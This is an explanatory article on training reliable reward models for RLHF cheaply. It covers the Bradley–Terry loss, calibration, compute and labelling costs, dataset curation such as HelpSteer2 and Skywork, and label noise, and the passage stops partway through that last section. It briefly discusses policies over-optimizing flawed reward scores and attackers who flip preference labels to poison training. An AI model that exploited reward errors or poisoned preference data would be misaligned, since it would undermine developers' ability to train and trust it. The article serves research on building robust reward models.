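# Training reliable reward models for language models with limited data and compute

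## What a reward model is and what it costs to train

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to measure how good the answer is. Developers use reward models in post-training, the stage that turns a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Some answers can be checked by a program, which can run code against tests or verify a sum. Reward models are used to score qualities that no such program can check, such as the tone of a letter or the clarity of an explanation.

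The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes it in three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers written by people. Second, they collect comparisons, in which an annotator reads one prompt with two answers and marks the better one, and fit a reward model to those judgements. Third, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

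Comparisons are practical because most people can pick the better of two answers far more easily than they can write an ideal one. The survey gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model named Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred the second answer. The reward model trains on thousands of such records, each with a prompt, a winner and a loser. Some annotators also rate how much better the winner is, but most teams discard that rating and keep only the choice of winner.

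The label records only which answer is closer to what people prefer, as Lambert defines the task in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (which has the same title as the survey), and both answers in a pair may be wrong. A single comparison therefore carries at most one bit of information, which is a large part of why reward models need so many comparisons.

### From comparisons to scores

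Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs a single number. The new layer is the reward head, and the rest of the model is the backbone. To score an answer, the program appends it to the prompt and runs the whole text through the backbone. The reward head then computes a weighted sum of the activations at the final token, the only position whose activations depend on the entire text.

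In LLaMA 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, this vector has 4,096 entries, so the head has about 4,096 weights. Nearly everything the reward model can do with language comes from the backbone, whose pretraining someone else has usually paid for. Developers can use the comparisons to train all the weights or only some. Liu and colleagues show that training only the head, with the backbone frozen, reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' vectors, which statisticians understand well.

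A comparison does not tell the developers what score either answer should have, so they need an assumption that connects scores with choices. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and answers A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising, on average over all comparisons, the loss

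loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

Suppose the reward model scores the winning answer 1.5 and the losing answer 0.5. The margin is 1, the probability the model assigns to the annotator's choice is σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the margin would be −1 and the loss would be 1.31.

| Margin (winner minus loser) | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss |
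|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A pair's effect on the weights also depends on its margin. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has size 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.27 for a margin of 1 and 0.73 for a margin of −1. Training therefore adjusts the weights most for pairs that the model orders wrongly. This is useful if the labels are right but harmful if they are wrong, because the loss is the same whether the error is in the label or the model. Repeated passes over the same data increase this harm, and Lambert reports that the most common practice is a single pass, to avoid overfitting.

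The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same probability and loss as 1.5 and 0.5, so comparisons can determine the differences between scores but not their level, however many are collected. The level can even vary from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt. A score of 4 for a piece of code and 2 for a poem therefore does not establish that the code was better.

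A rule such as "show the user any answer that scores above 3" therefore has no basis in the training data. Getting a real probability from a score requires a further calibration step, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

Scaling all the scores, unlike shifting them, changes the predicted probabilities. If every score doubles, the margin in the example becomes 2 and the probability rises from 0.73 to 0.88, but the order of the answers stays the same. A reward model can therefore rank answers correctly and still assign the wrong probabilities.

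### Improving the policy with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which requires no further training. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring answers. In *Lecture 2* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert suggests generating 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, because selection is noisy with too few. He also describes a variant that keeps the highest-scoring answers across all prompts, and warns that it can favour easy prompts. This variant also compares scores between prompts, although the training data does not determine how those scores should compare.

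Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the high-scoring answers somewhat more probable. The cycle then starts again with the updated policy. Left alone, this process would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

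maximise: average score − β × KL(policy, starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. The best policy for this objective gives each answer its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

If one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. The increase is the same whether the extra point reflects real quality or a mistake by the reward model, so a small β is suitable only when the reward model is highly trustworthy. Optimizing a flawed score too hard leads to over-optimization, where scores keep rising while true quality stalls or falls.

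### Training without a separate scorer

The same formula suggests a shortcut. If the best policy follows from the scores, one can also run the calculation backwards and recover the scores from the policy:

score = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant is hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry margin. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the remaining expression into the loss given above and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It does not fit a reward model or require the policy to generate answers during training. Lambert's *Lecture 6* shows that the core of the loss takes a few lines of code.

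DPO reduces computing costs but not labelling costs, because it needs the same comparisons, whether from people or from another model. It also learns only from the answers in its dataset, whereas reinforcement learning keeps producing new ones. Because its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, training can make the preferred answer less probable, provided that the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

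Developers still use DPO. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, both went through a DPO stage, and so did NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, on data that a reward model had scored. Lambert describes DPO as a path to a good model but not the best one. Liu and colleagues write that an explicit reward model can be the better choice when data are scarce or when the assumed link between scores and choices may be wrong, and that DPO is most attractive when the policy can represent the preferences well. A team also needs a scorer for best-of-N, for filtering training data, and for any method that must grade answers generated after the annotators finished their work.

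### What "reliable" means

A reliable reward model has three properties. People often call a model reliable when it does well on a benchmark, but that covers only one of them, and a model can have that one without the other two.

The first property is that the model ranks new pairs correctly. Pairwise accuracy measures how often the model gives the labelled winner the higher score in held-out comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. The comparisons must be new because a large backbone can memorise its training pairs, especially when labels are few. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, argue that training a flexible network on very little feedback leads to wrong scores on inputs the training data did not cover.

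The second property is calibration, which means that the margins reflect the right level of confidence. Among all pairs to which the model assigns a probability of 0.73, the predicted winner should win about 73% of the time. If annotators split 60 to 40 on a pair, the margin should be about 0.4, and a margin of 3 would be a mistake even if it favored the response that most annotators preferred. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups predictions of similar probability and averages the gap between predicted and actual frequency across the groups, weighted by group size. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, treats accuracy and calibration as complementary and measures both.

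Accuracy and calibration often improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that, on the benchmark RewardBench, accuracy rose from 69.6% for a baseline model to 81.0% and 90.9% for two versions of a new method, while calibration error fell from 26.7% to 10.6% and 5.2%. These calibration figures concern grades of bad, normal and good, not the margins of pairs. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) examined reward models on RewardBench 2 and found that calibration tracks accuracy strongly but not perfectly. Accuracy is therefore a fair first guess at calibration, but a poor substitute for measuring it when a team plans to use the margins, for instance to discard doubtful labels or to decide which pairs a person should look at.

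The third property is the hardest to achieve. The reward model must stay correct on the answers that a policy produces while training against it, and those answers differ from the ones in the comparisons. Training favors answers that score high, including those the reward model scores high by mistake, so an error that is rare in the test set can become common in the policy's output.

Which pairs a scorer mislabels also matters. For training on pairs, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows analytically that flipping one label changes the update by an amount that depends on the pair, so two scorers with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions. The paper gives this as a possible reason why scorers that judge well sometimes train policies poorly, but does not measure how much of that problem it explains.

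*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) cites several empirical studies in which ranking accuracy correlated poorly with the quality of the policy after RLHF. It proposes weighting each ranking error by the harm it would do in training. Across three model families, this weighted measure usually predicted policy quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. Lambert's description of benchmark accuracy as "a proxy for a proxy" in *Lecture 8* seems fair on this evidence.

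The third property can be tested directly where an answer key exists. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, against a language-model judge whose output had been calibrated beforehand, and compared the judge's probabilities with the key on all 25,600 answers the policy wrote during a run. The judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more ordinary judge built on the same backbone, and the average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. This is encouraging, but the tasks had definite right answers. For open-ended writing, people would need to label the policy's new answers to run the same check.

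### Four separate costs

"Cheap" is as ambiguous as "reliable". A reward model has four costs, and a method that lowers one of them often raises another.

Labels are usually the first cost of training a reward model. A team pays annotators for each comparison or pays for calls to a model that does the labelling, and the price per label differs greatly between the two. The team also pays for work that the price per label leaves out, such as writing the instructions and throwing away bad batches.

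Each comparison contains two answers, so training on 10,000 comparisons means running 20,000 texts through the backbone and computing gradients for each. A single pass over the data takes little compute by the standards of language-model training. For a small team, memory is often the tighter limit, because full fine-tuning has to store gradients and optimiser values as well as the weights. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, was designed largely to reduce this memory use.

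Scoring compute is easy to overlook because it is needed only after the reward model is trained. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), as in RLHF generally, the reinforcement-learning stage starts from prompts alone, so the reward model has to score each answer as the policy writes it during training. Rejection sampling with 20 answers to each of 5,000 prompts requires 100,000 scorings. A training step on a text takes roughly three times as much compute as scoring it, so those scorings use more compute than training the reward model on 10,000 comparisons. PPO also needs more memory, because the reward model usually shares the hardware with the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model and a further network that estimates future reward. An LLM judge that writes out its reasoning before each verdict uses even more compute per answer.

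The fourth cost is labels for testing. These comparisons must stay out of the training set, and they should be more accurate than the training labels because errors in them distort every decision based on the test. Lambert suggests evaluating on 50 to 200 examples while tuning a small reward model. A set of that size will reveal a broken model, but it is too small to show which of two good models is better. This cost recurs because the third property concerns answers that appear only as the policy changes, so checking it takes fresh labels during or after policy training.

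Considering the four costs separately helps avoid savings on one that increase another. A larger backbone may learn more from each label, but it needs more compute every time it scores a response. An LLM judge can work without training labels, but it shifts the expense to scoring. Downloading someone else's reward model removes the first two costs but doesn't change the other two.

### Why small teams rarely have human data

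Buying many careful human comparisons is the obvious way to get a trustworthy reward model, but few teams manage it, for reasons Lambert describes in the textbook's chapter on preference data. His example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000. Such a contract typically delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches while they and the vendor settle what they want. Vendors have limited capacity and favour buyers with large budgets and well-known names, so a newcomer may have to wait. The buyer also needs a working training pipeline before the first batch arrives, to check whether the data are helping while there is still time to change the instructions.

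Public data fill only part of the gap. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The largest recent public sets of human preferences are NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections. Existing data are also an imperfect fit for a new project, because the best comparisons are between answers from the model being trained or its close relatives. Models differ in how they write, so a reward model trained on one model's answers has had few examples of another's style to learn from.

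Many new teams therefore skip human data and take one of two routes. In the first, a strong language model compares responses, and the team trains a reward model or runs DPO on the resulting labels. Liu and colleagues report that such AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks like summarisation and dialogue at a much lower cost. They add that any bias or overconfidence in the labelling model passes into the training objective, which is why many systems keep some human labels as a reference.

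The second route is to use a published reward model unchanged. This is the cheapest way to start, but it is weakest on the third property because the publisher trained the model on comparisons between other models' answers. The team cannot tell from a benchmark score whether the reward model will stay reliable on a new policy, so people still have to label a few of that policy's answers.

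## How many comparisons and how large a model are needed

The number of comparisons and the size of the backbone largely determine what a reward model costs. Statistical theory predicts how many comparisons are needed in the simplest case, training only a linear reward head on a frozen backbone. Experiments on real preference data confirm that extra comparisons bring diminishing returns, and show that which comparisons are chosen and how carefully they are labelled can matter more than a tenfold difference in their number.

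### The error rate for a linear scorer

With the backbone frozen, training is a logistic regression on one vector z per comparison, the difference between the two answers' features (their final-token activations). The regression fits one weight for each of z's d entries, and d depends on the backbone. Liu and colleagues list it as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B.

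Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly for some true set of weights. Even at those weights, each comparison pushes the fit slightly, because the annotator's choice is 1 or 0 while the predicted probability lies in between. The push is z multiplied by that gap. The gaps average out to zero, so in any one direction the average push over n comparisons shrinks like 1/√n. There are d directions, and squared pushes add up across them, which makes the total about √(d/n). Training stops where the curvature of the loss, γ, cancels this remaining push, so

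error in the margins ≈ (constant / γ) × √(d/n).

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound of this form for the root-mean-square error over the training pairs. They also show that, for a policy built on the scores, no method can improve on √(d/n) by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The curvature is 0.25 for two equally good answers but only 0.045 when the scores differ by 3. With a difference that large, annotators almost always choose the same answer, so their labels give little information about its size.

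Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons. For LLaMA 7B, √(d/n) is 2.9 with 500 comparisons, 0.9 with 5,000 and 0.29 with 50,000. The constants are unknown, so these figures are useful only relative to each other. With 500 comparisons and 4,096 weights, a linear head can almost always fit every label perfectly, even if the labels are random, so its accuracy on the training pairs is no evidence that it will do well on new ones.

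Real text requires fewer comparisons than the worst case. Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful prompts and answers usually lie near a surface with far fewer than d dimensions. Penalizing large weights can take advantage of this, which helps explain how a probe trained on about 500 labels can work (a later section covers such probes).

### Why the choice of pairs matters

The bound above applies to pairs like those in the training set but not to answers the set rarely includes, and collecting more of the same data may not help with those. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with only four possible answers in which picking the answer with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 in true reward on average, however large n is. Lowering the scores of rarely compared answers before picking avoids the problem, and the loss then shrinks like 1/√n.

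When each item simply has its own score, comparing A only with B and C only with D cannot place A relative to C, no matter how many labels annotators provide. A long chain of comparisons connects all the items, but errors accumulate along it. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that the error depends on how well connected the graph of comparisons is, and that comparing every item with every other reaches the best possible rate.

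Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend this idea to any family of reward models. They start from the fact that a scorer orders a pair correctly whenever its error in the margin is smaller than the true margin. An error of 1 is harmless if the true margin is 2 but may reverse the order if it is 0.5. For any threshold k, this leads to the bound

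accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true margin above k) − (constant × complexity) / (k² × connectivity).

The complexity term shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Connectivity is the smallest ratio, across all pairs of scorers, of their disagreement on the training pairs to their disagreement on the test distribution. If two scorers agree on nearly every training pair but disagree much more on the test distribution, connectivity is low, and which scorer is right cannot be determined from the training data.

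Pukdee and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data with a known true score. Stretching the margins without changing the ranking raised accuracy substantially with few comparisons, and the advantage narrowed as their number grew. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

They then trained linear heads on a frozen Llama 3.1 8B, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, SHP comes from Reddit, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They tested the heads on UltraFeedback pairs that a strong reward model had relabelled.

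| Training data (10,000 pairs) | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

With n held fixed, accuracy varied by eight points across datasets. SHP has the smallest margins but beat both safety datasets, which fits its much higher connectivity to the test pairs. Margin size and connectivity are still only a rough guide to accuracy, since PKU-SafeRLHF is worse than HH-RLHF on both but scored slightly higher. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the test.

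A team can also widen the margins by generating several answers and pairing the best with another. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that margins grow in proportion to the number of candidates N, but connectivity can fall exponentially because the comparisons concentrate on a few top answers. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2.

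The apparent fourfold saving in labels depends on how the team finds the best answer. According to the paper, this takes log₂N pairwise comparisons, or four for N = 16, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which needs 15 matches to find a winner. At 15 comparisons each, the 2,048 pairs would take 30,720 judgements, far more than the 8,192 they replace. The method saves labour only if an annotator can pick the best of 16 nearly at a glance, which is plausible for images but not for long answers.

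Filtering an existing dataset can also widen the margins. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a first reward model on HH-RLHF and dropped the pairs to which it gave small margins. The gain from cleaner pairs could offset or exceed the loss of data. Labelling close pairs more thoroughly would be very expensive, because by their calculation it takes 97 annotations to estimate how annotators split on an evenly matched pair to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence. However, the filter also removes the pairs that teach a model to separate two good answers, which matters if the policy is already strong.

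### What extra comparisons bring

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compared HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of votes from the LMSYS chatbot arena, using backbones of 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. More data improved results on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but less so for larger backbones. PKU-SafeRLHF gave the largest average gain, between 2.4% and 4.7% each time the amount of data doubled.

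On RewardBench, whose tasks differ from the training data, adding pairs often did not improve scores and sometimes lowered them. In one comparison, a model trained on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF scored higher than one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Regardless of sample size, UltraFeedback gave the best results on chat, HH-RLHF on reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF on safety. These results agree with those on connectivity and suggest that a team should look for pairs close to its own task before looking for more pairs.

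Shen and colleagues also swapped the winner and loser in 30% of the training pairs. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, which the paper describes as robust. That measure understates the loss because guessing already scores 50%. A model that fell from 70% to 55% would keep 79% of its peak accuracy but lose three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The swapped labels also pulled the predicted probabilities towards 0.5, so they can damage the margins more than the ranking.

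One experiment on information content compared pairs whose two answers had dissimilar text embeddings with a random sample of equal size. The dissimilar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to the larger ones. Dissimilarity between embeddings is easy to measure, but it is apparently a poor proxy for a large difference in quality.

Better scores are only a means to a better policy, and there the returns diminish even faster. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat policy training as picking the best of many candidate answers. The best of m random draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows only as √(log m), and M comparisons can reveal something about at most 2M answers. Their upper bound on the gain in true reward is

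gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is not the limit, moving from 500 to 5,000 comparisons raises the bound by about 15%, and moving on to 50,000 raises it by a further 12%. With a smaller p the relative gains are larger. The same formula links the amount of data to how far a policy can move before over-optimization sets in, which a later section discusses.

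The researchers tested the square-root-of-log form with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled the comparisons in place of human annotators, so the experiment is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for any forecast about human labels.

### HelpSteer2: ten thousand careful pairs

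*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from NVIDIA, is the best-known case for a small dataset. The dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each. At least three annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and two more joined when the first three disagreed strongly. NVIDIA and its vendor clarified the instructions along the way, removed unreliable annotators and discarded about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the initial collection to 0.79 in the final data, on a version of Cohen's kappa where 1 is perfect agreement.

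The same Llama 3 70B backbone scored 88.8% on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2, compared with 79.1% when trained on Open Assistant, 73.9% on HH-RLHF and 66.1% on the original HelpSteer, which used one annotator per answer. HH-RLHF is roughly ten times larger than HelpSteer2.

Careful labelling is only part of the explanation. The answers in HelpSteer2 came from stronger models than those in the first HelpSteer. The team also trained the reward model to predict the ratings directly, without the Bradley–Terry loss, so each answer provided five graded ratings instead of the single binary choice that an ordinary pair provides. When the team later converted the ratings into preference pairs for DPO, it had to drop the ties, leaving only 7,221 training pairs.

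*ResponseRank* (2025) gives separate evidence that information about preference strength reduces the number of labeled pairs needed. Its best variant used agreement between annotators as a sign of that strength and matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs.

The size of HelpSteer2's lead also depends on the test. On older test sets that Wang and colleagues report separately, all four Llama models scored between 66.5% and 68.8%, and the one trained on HelpSteer2 scored lowest. The dataset also took more work to produce than its size suggests. An average of 3.4 annotators read each answer, for a total of about 73,000 readings, so a team that budgets for 10,000 quick judgements should not expect the same result.

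### Skywork-Reward-V2: curation at scale

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million existing pairs, mostly from public datasets of uneven quality, and used a small amount of careful human work to decide which ones to trust.

The first stage built up about one million pairs over eight rounds. For each pair, a language model described the task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and how an annotator should decide. Human annotators then verified a subset of the pairs, which formed the gold set. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code executed before judging it. They could consult language models but had to make the decision themselves.

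Each round trained a reward model on the silver set, which language models had labelled, and tested it on the human-verified gold set. For every gold pair that the reward model got wrong, the pipeline fetched up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. It fetched only one for a pair that the model got right with a probability of 0.9. Several LLM judges labelled the new pairs, with similar human-verified examples in their prompts, and their votes decided each label.

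The second stage needed no further human work. The pipeline accepted a pair if the best reward model so far agreed with its label, and sent the rest to the LLM judges. Another filter used a second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, and kept a pair if that model agreed with the label and either the judges or the best reward model did too. The two stages kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs.

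The team trained reward models on these pairs with the plain Bradley–Terry loss and averaged their scores over seven benchmarks.

| Reward model | Average of seven benchmarks | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 84.1 |
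| Best earlier open model (INF-ORM, 70B) | 73.8 | 76.5 |

The 1.7B model beat the best earlier 70B model on average while needing about a fortieth of the compute to score an answer. It won on five of the seven benchmarks and lost on RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

Both the amount and the quality of the data had changed, so the team ran ablations on an early version with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the initial seed data. With curated pairs, however, scores kept rising as the data grew. About 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the mixture, were enough for an 8B model to outscore the earlier 70B model.

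In the first round of curation, filtering by LLM judges alone added 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation added 2.3 points. Showing the judges similar human-verified examples added 0.9 points over plain LLM labelling and took almost no extra resources.

The score also depended on how the annotators worked. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the seed model's score of 71.0 by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points with the generated descriptions and 3.2 with the full protocol of searches and tools. This may be the paper's most useful result for a small team, because it concerns an ordinary labelling budget. But the ablations cover a single round and do not show how the gains would add up over all eight.

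### Small and large backbones

The Skywork results show that good data can make up for a small backbone, but better on some skills than others. Moving from the 0.6B to the 8B Qwen3 model raised accuracy on the factuality part of RewardBench 2 from 58.2% to 79.8%, but on mathematics only from 71.6% to 77.0%. A plausible reason is that a reward model cannot mark down a false claim if its backbone lacks the relevant fact, and preference pairs teach facts slowly.

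Backbones of the same size can also perform very differently. Trained on the same pairs, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.5 points higher than Qwen3 8B, a wider gap than between Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 8B. Trying two or three backbones of the same size is therefore worth the compute.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a similar division between skills at a larger scale. They trained backbones from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, labelled by votes. The models got steadily better at detecting deliberately flawed answers as data and model size increased. On questions with definite answers, mainly the larger models improved, and on tests of subjective preference there was no clear trend with either data or model size. Further training on human preferences worked better from these models than from ordinary backbones, especially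 when human data were scarce.

A larger scorer can also help when the policy is small. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* trained a 4B policy against LLM judges of 0.6B to 14B. The 14B judge produced the strongest policy when the judges answered without written reasoning, but the 8B judge did slightly better than the 14B one when they reasoned first. These judges write a verdict and have no reward head, so the result may not apply exactly to reward models that have one.

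### What to expect from 500, 5,000 or 50,000 pairs

Expectations for 500 pairs rest mainly on theory. A fully fine-tuned model could easily memorize the set, and even a linear head has more weights than labels, so it could overfit too unless the team penalizes large weights. A downloaded reward model, such as Skywork's 1.7B model, would probably score responses better, and the team could keep most of the 500 pairs to check it on their own prompts. This advice is an inference from the error rate and the benchmark results, since none of the experiments above compared the two options directly.

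A team with 5,000 pairs can only estimate its results from measurements at smaller and larger sizes. At 10,000 pairs, linear heads on an 8B backbone scored 74% to 82%, depending on how well the data matched the test. If the gains per doubling measured by Shen and colleagues apply, halving the data would lower the score by up to about five points. That is less than the difference between a well-matched dataset and a poorly matched one. HelpSteer2 suggests that a large backbone and graded labels can do much better, but its labels were collected with unusual care.

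The evidence is more direct at 50,000 pairs, because developers train production reward models on sets of about this size. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA used 82,000 pairs, including HelpSteer2 and the 40,000 pairs of HelpSteer3. The company added harder pairs by having a stronger model write the bad answer and a weaker model write the good one. At this size, more pairs of the same kind should bring only small gains. The Skywork ablations, which started with a seed set of about 80,000 pairs, suggest spending the next part of the budget on checking existing labels.

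## How common wrong labels are and what damage they do

Checking existing labels is worth the money only if many of them are wrong and the errors do real harm. Both are hard to establish, because labels can be wrong in several ways, and some of these errors barely change a reward model's score on the usual test.

### Four kinds of wrong label

The simplest kind is careless error, where an annotator misreads the prompt or clicks the wrong button, or a labelling program has a bug. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from a dataset built on UltraFeedback. The prompt asked only for a topic label, a single integer between 1 and 14. The answer marked as better began with the correct number but continued with a long series of further problems and solutions, many of them wrong. A bug can mislabel many examples at once. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recalls a scoring error in UltraFeedback itself,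 which people noticed only months after release, by reading the data. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

Real disagreement differs from labeling error because two careful people may want different things from an answer. The Bradley–Terry model can represent this as a small difference between the two answers' rewards. But most datasets hold only one label per pair, so a minority vote looks the same as a mistake. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that collecting more data is unlikely to resolve this uncertainty. More votes on the same pair would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

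Systematic bias pushes many labels in the same direction, for example when annotators or LLM judges favour long answers. Collecting more labels averages out careless errors but does not remove this bias.

The last kind of wrong label comes from deliberate corruption. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies attackers who can flip up to a fixed number of labels, including some who choose the pairs with the greatest impact on training. When attackers choose pairs this way, the share of flipped labels is a poor measure of the harm.

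### How many labels are wrong

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the noise in five public datasets to motivate SelectiveRM, a training method that tolerates noise.

| Dataset | Labelled by | Samples | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
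| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The flags come from Cleanlab, an open-source tool based on the method in *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019). The user trains a classifier on the noisy labels by cross-validation, so that each example's predicted probabilities come from a model that wasn't trained on its label. Cleanlab then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average predicted probability of that class among the examples labeled with it. It flags an example when the predicted probability of a class other than its label reaches that class's threshold.

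Suppose answers labelled "good" receive an average 0.8 probability of being good. Cleanlab then flags an answer labelled "bad" if its probability of being good is 0.85, but not if it is 0.7.

A flag means that a classifier disagrees with a label, and the classifier may be wrong. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), researchers showed flagged labels from widely used test sets to five people each, and counted a label as wrong only if fewer than three agreed with it. Some flagged labels proved correct, and in other cases a majority thought that both the given label and the one the classifier suggested applied.

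The estimates for preference data need even more caution. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half the number of samples in the table, so the classifier apparently judged each answer on its own. A good answer that lost to a better one would then look mislabelled. A classifier that did no better than chance would also flag about half of all labels, because its probabilities and both thresholds would be near 0.5. The 48% for SHP may mainly reflect how hard it is to predict a Reddit reply's success from the reply alone.

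For the three datasets with low noise estimates, Pan and colleagues trained on ratings of individual answers, such as helpfulness or severity of harm. If they estimated noise in those same labels, the 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF applies to severity ratings, not comparisons. The table therefore doesn't reliably rank the datasets by label quality.

Agreement between annotators gives a simpler estimate of the error rate. If every pair has a right answer and two people each mislabel it independently with probability ε, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Shen and colleagues cite agreement rates of 76% for summarisation and 73% for general instructions, which correspond to error rates of about 14% and 16%. For HH-RLHF, researchers and annotators agreed 63% of the time. Wu takes this to imply 10% to 15% noise, but the formula gives about 25%.

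Some of that is real disagreement, which the formula counts as error. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found noise of 20% to 40% in labels from both people and language models. A team that buys one ordinary vote per pair should probably plan for about one wrong label in five.

### What random flips do to the scores

The simplest model of noise flips every label with the same probability ε, whatever the pair. If a share p of careful labels would favour answer A, the share that favours A after the flips is

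observed share = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p).

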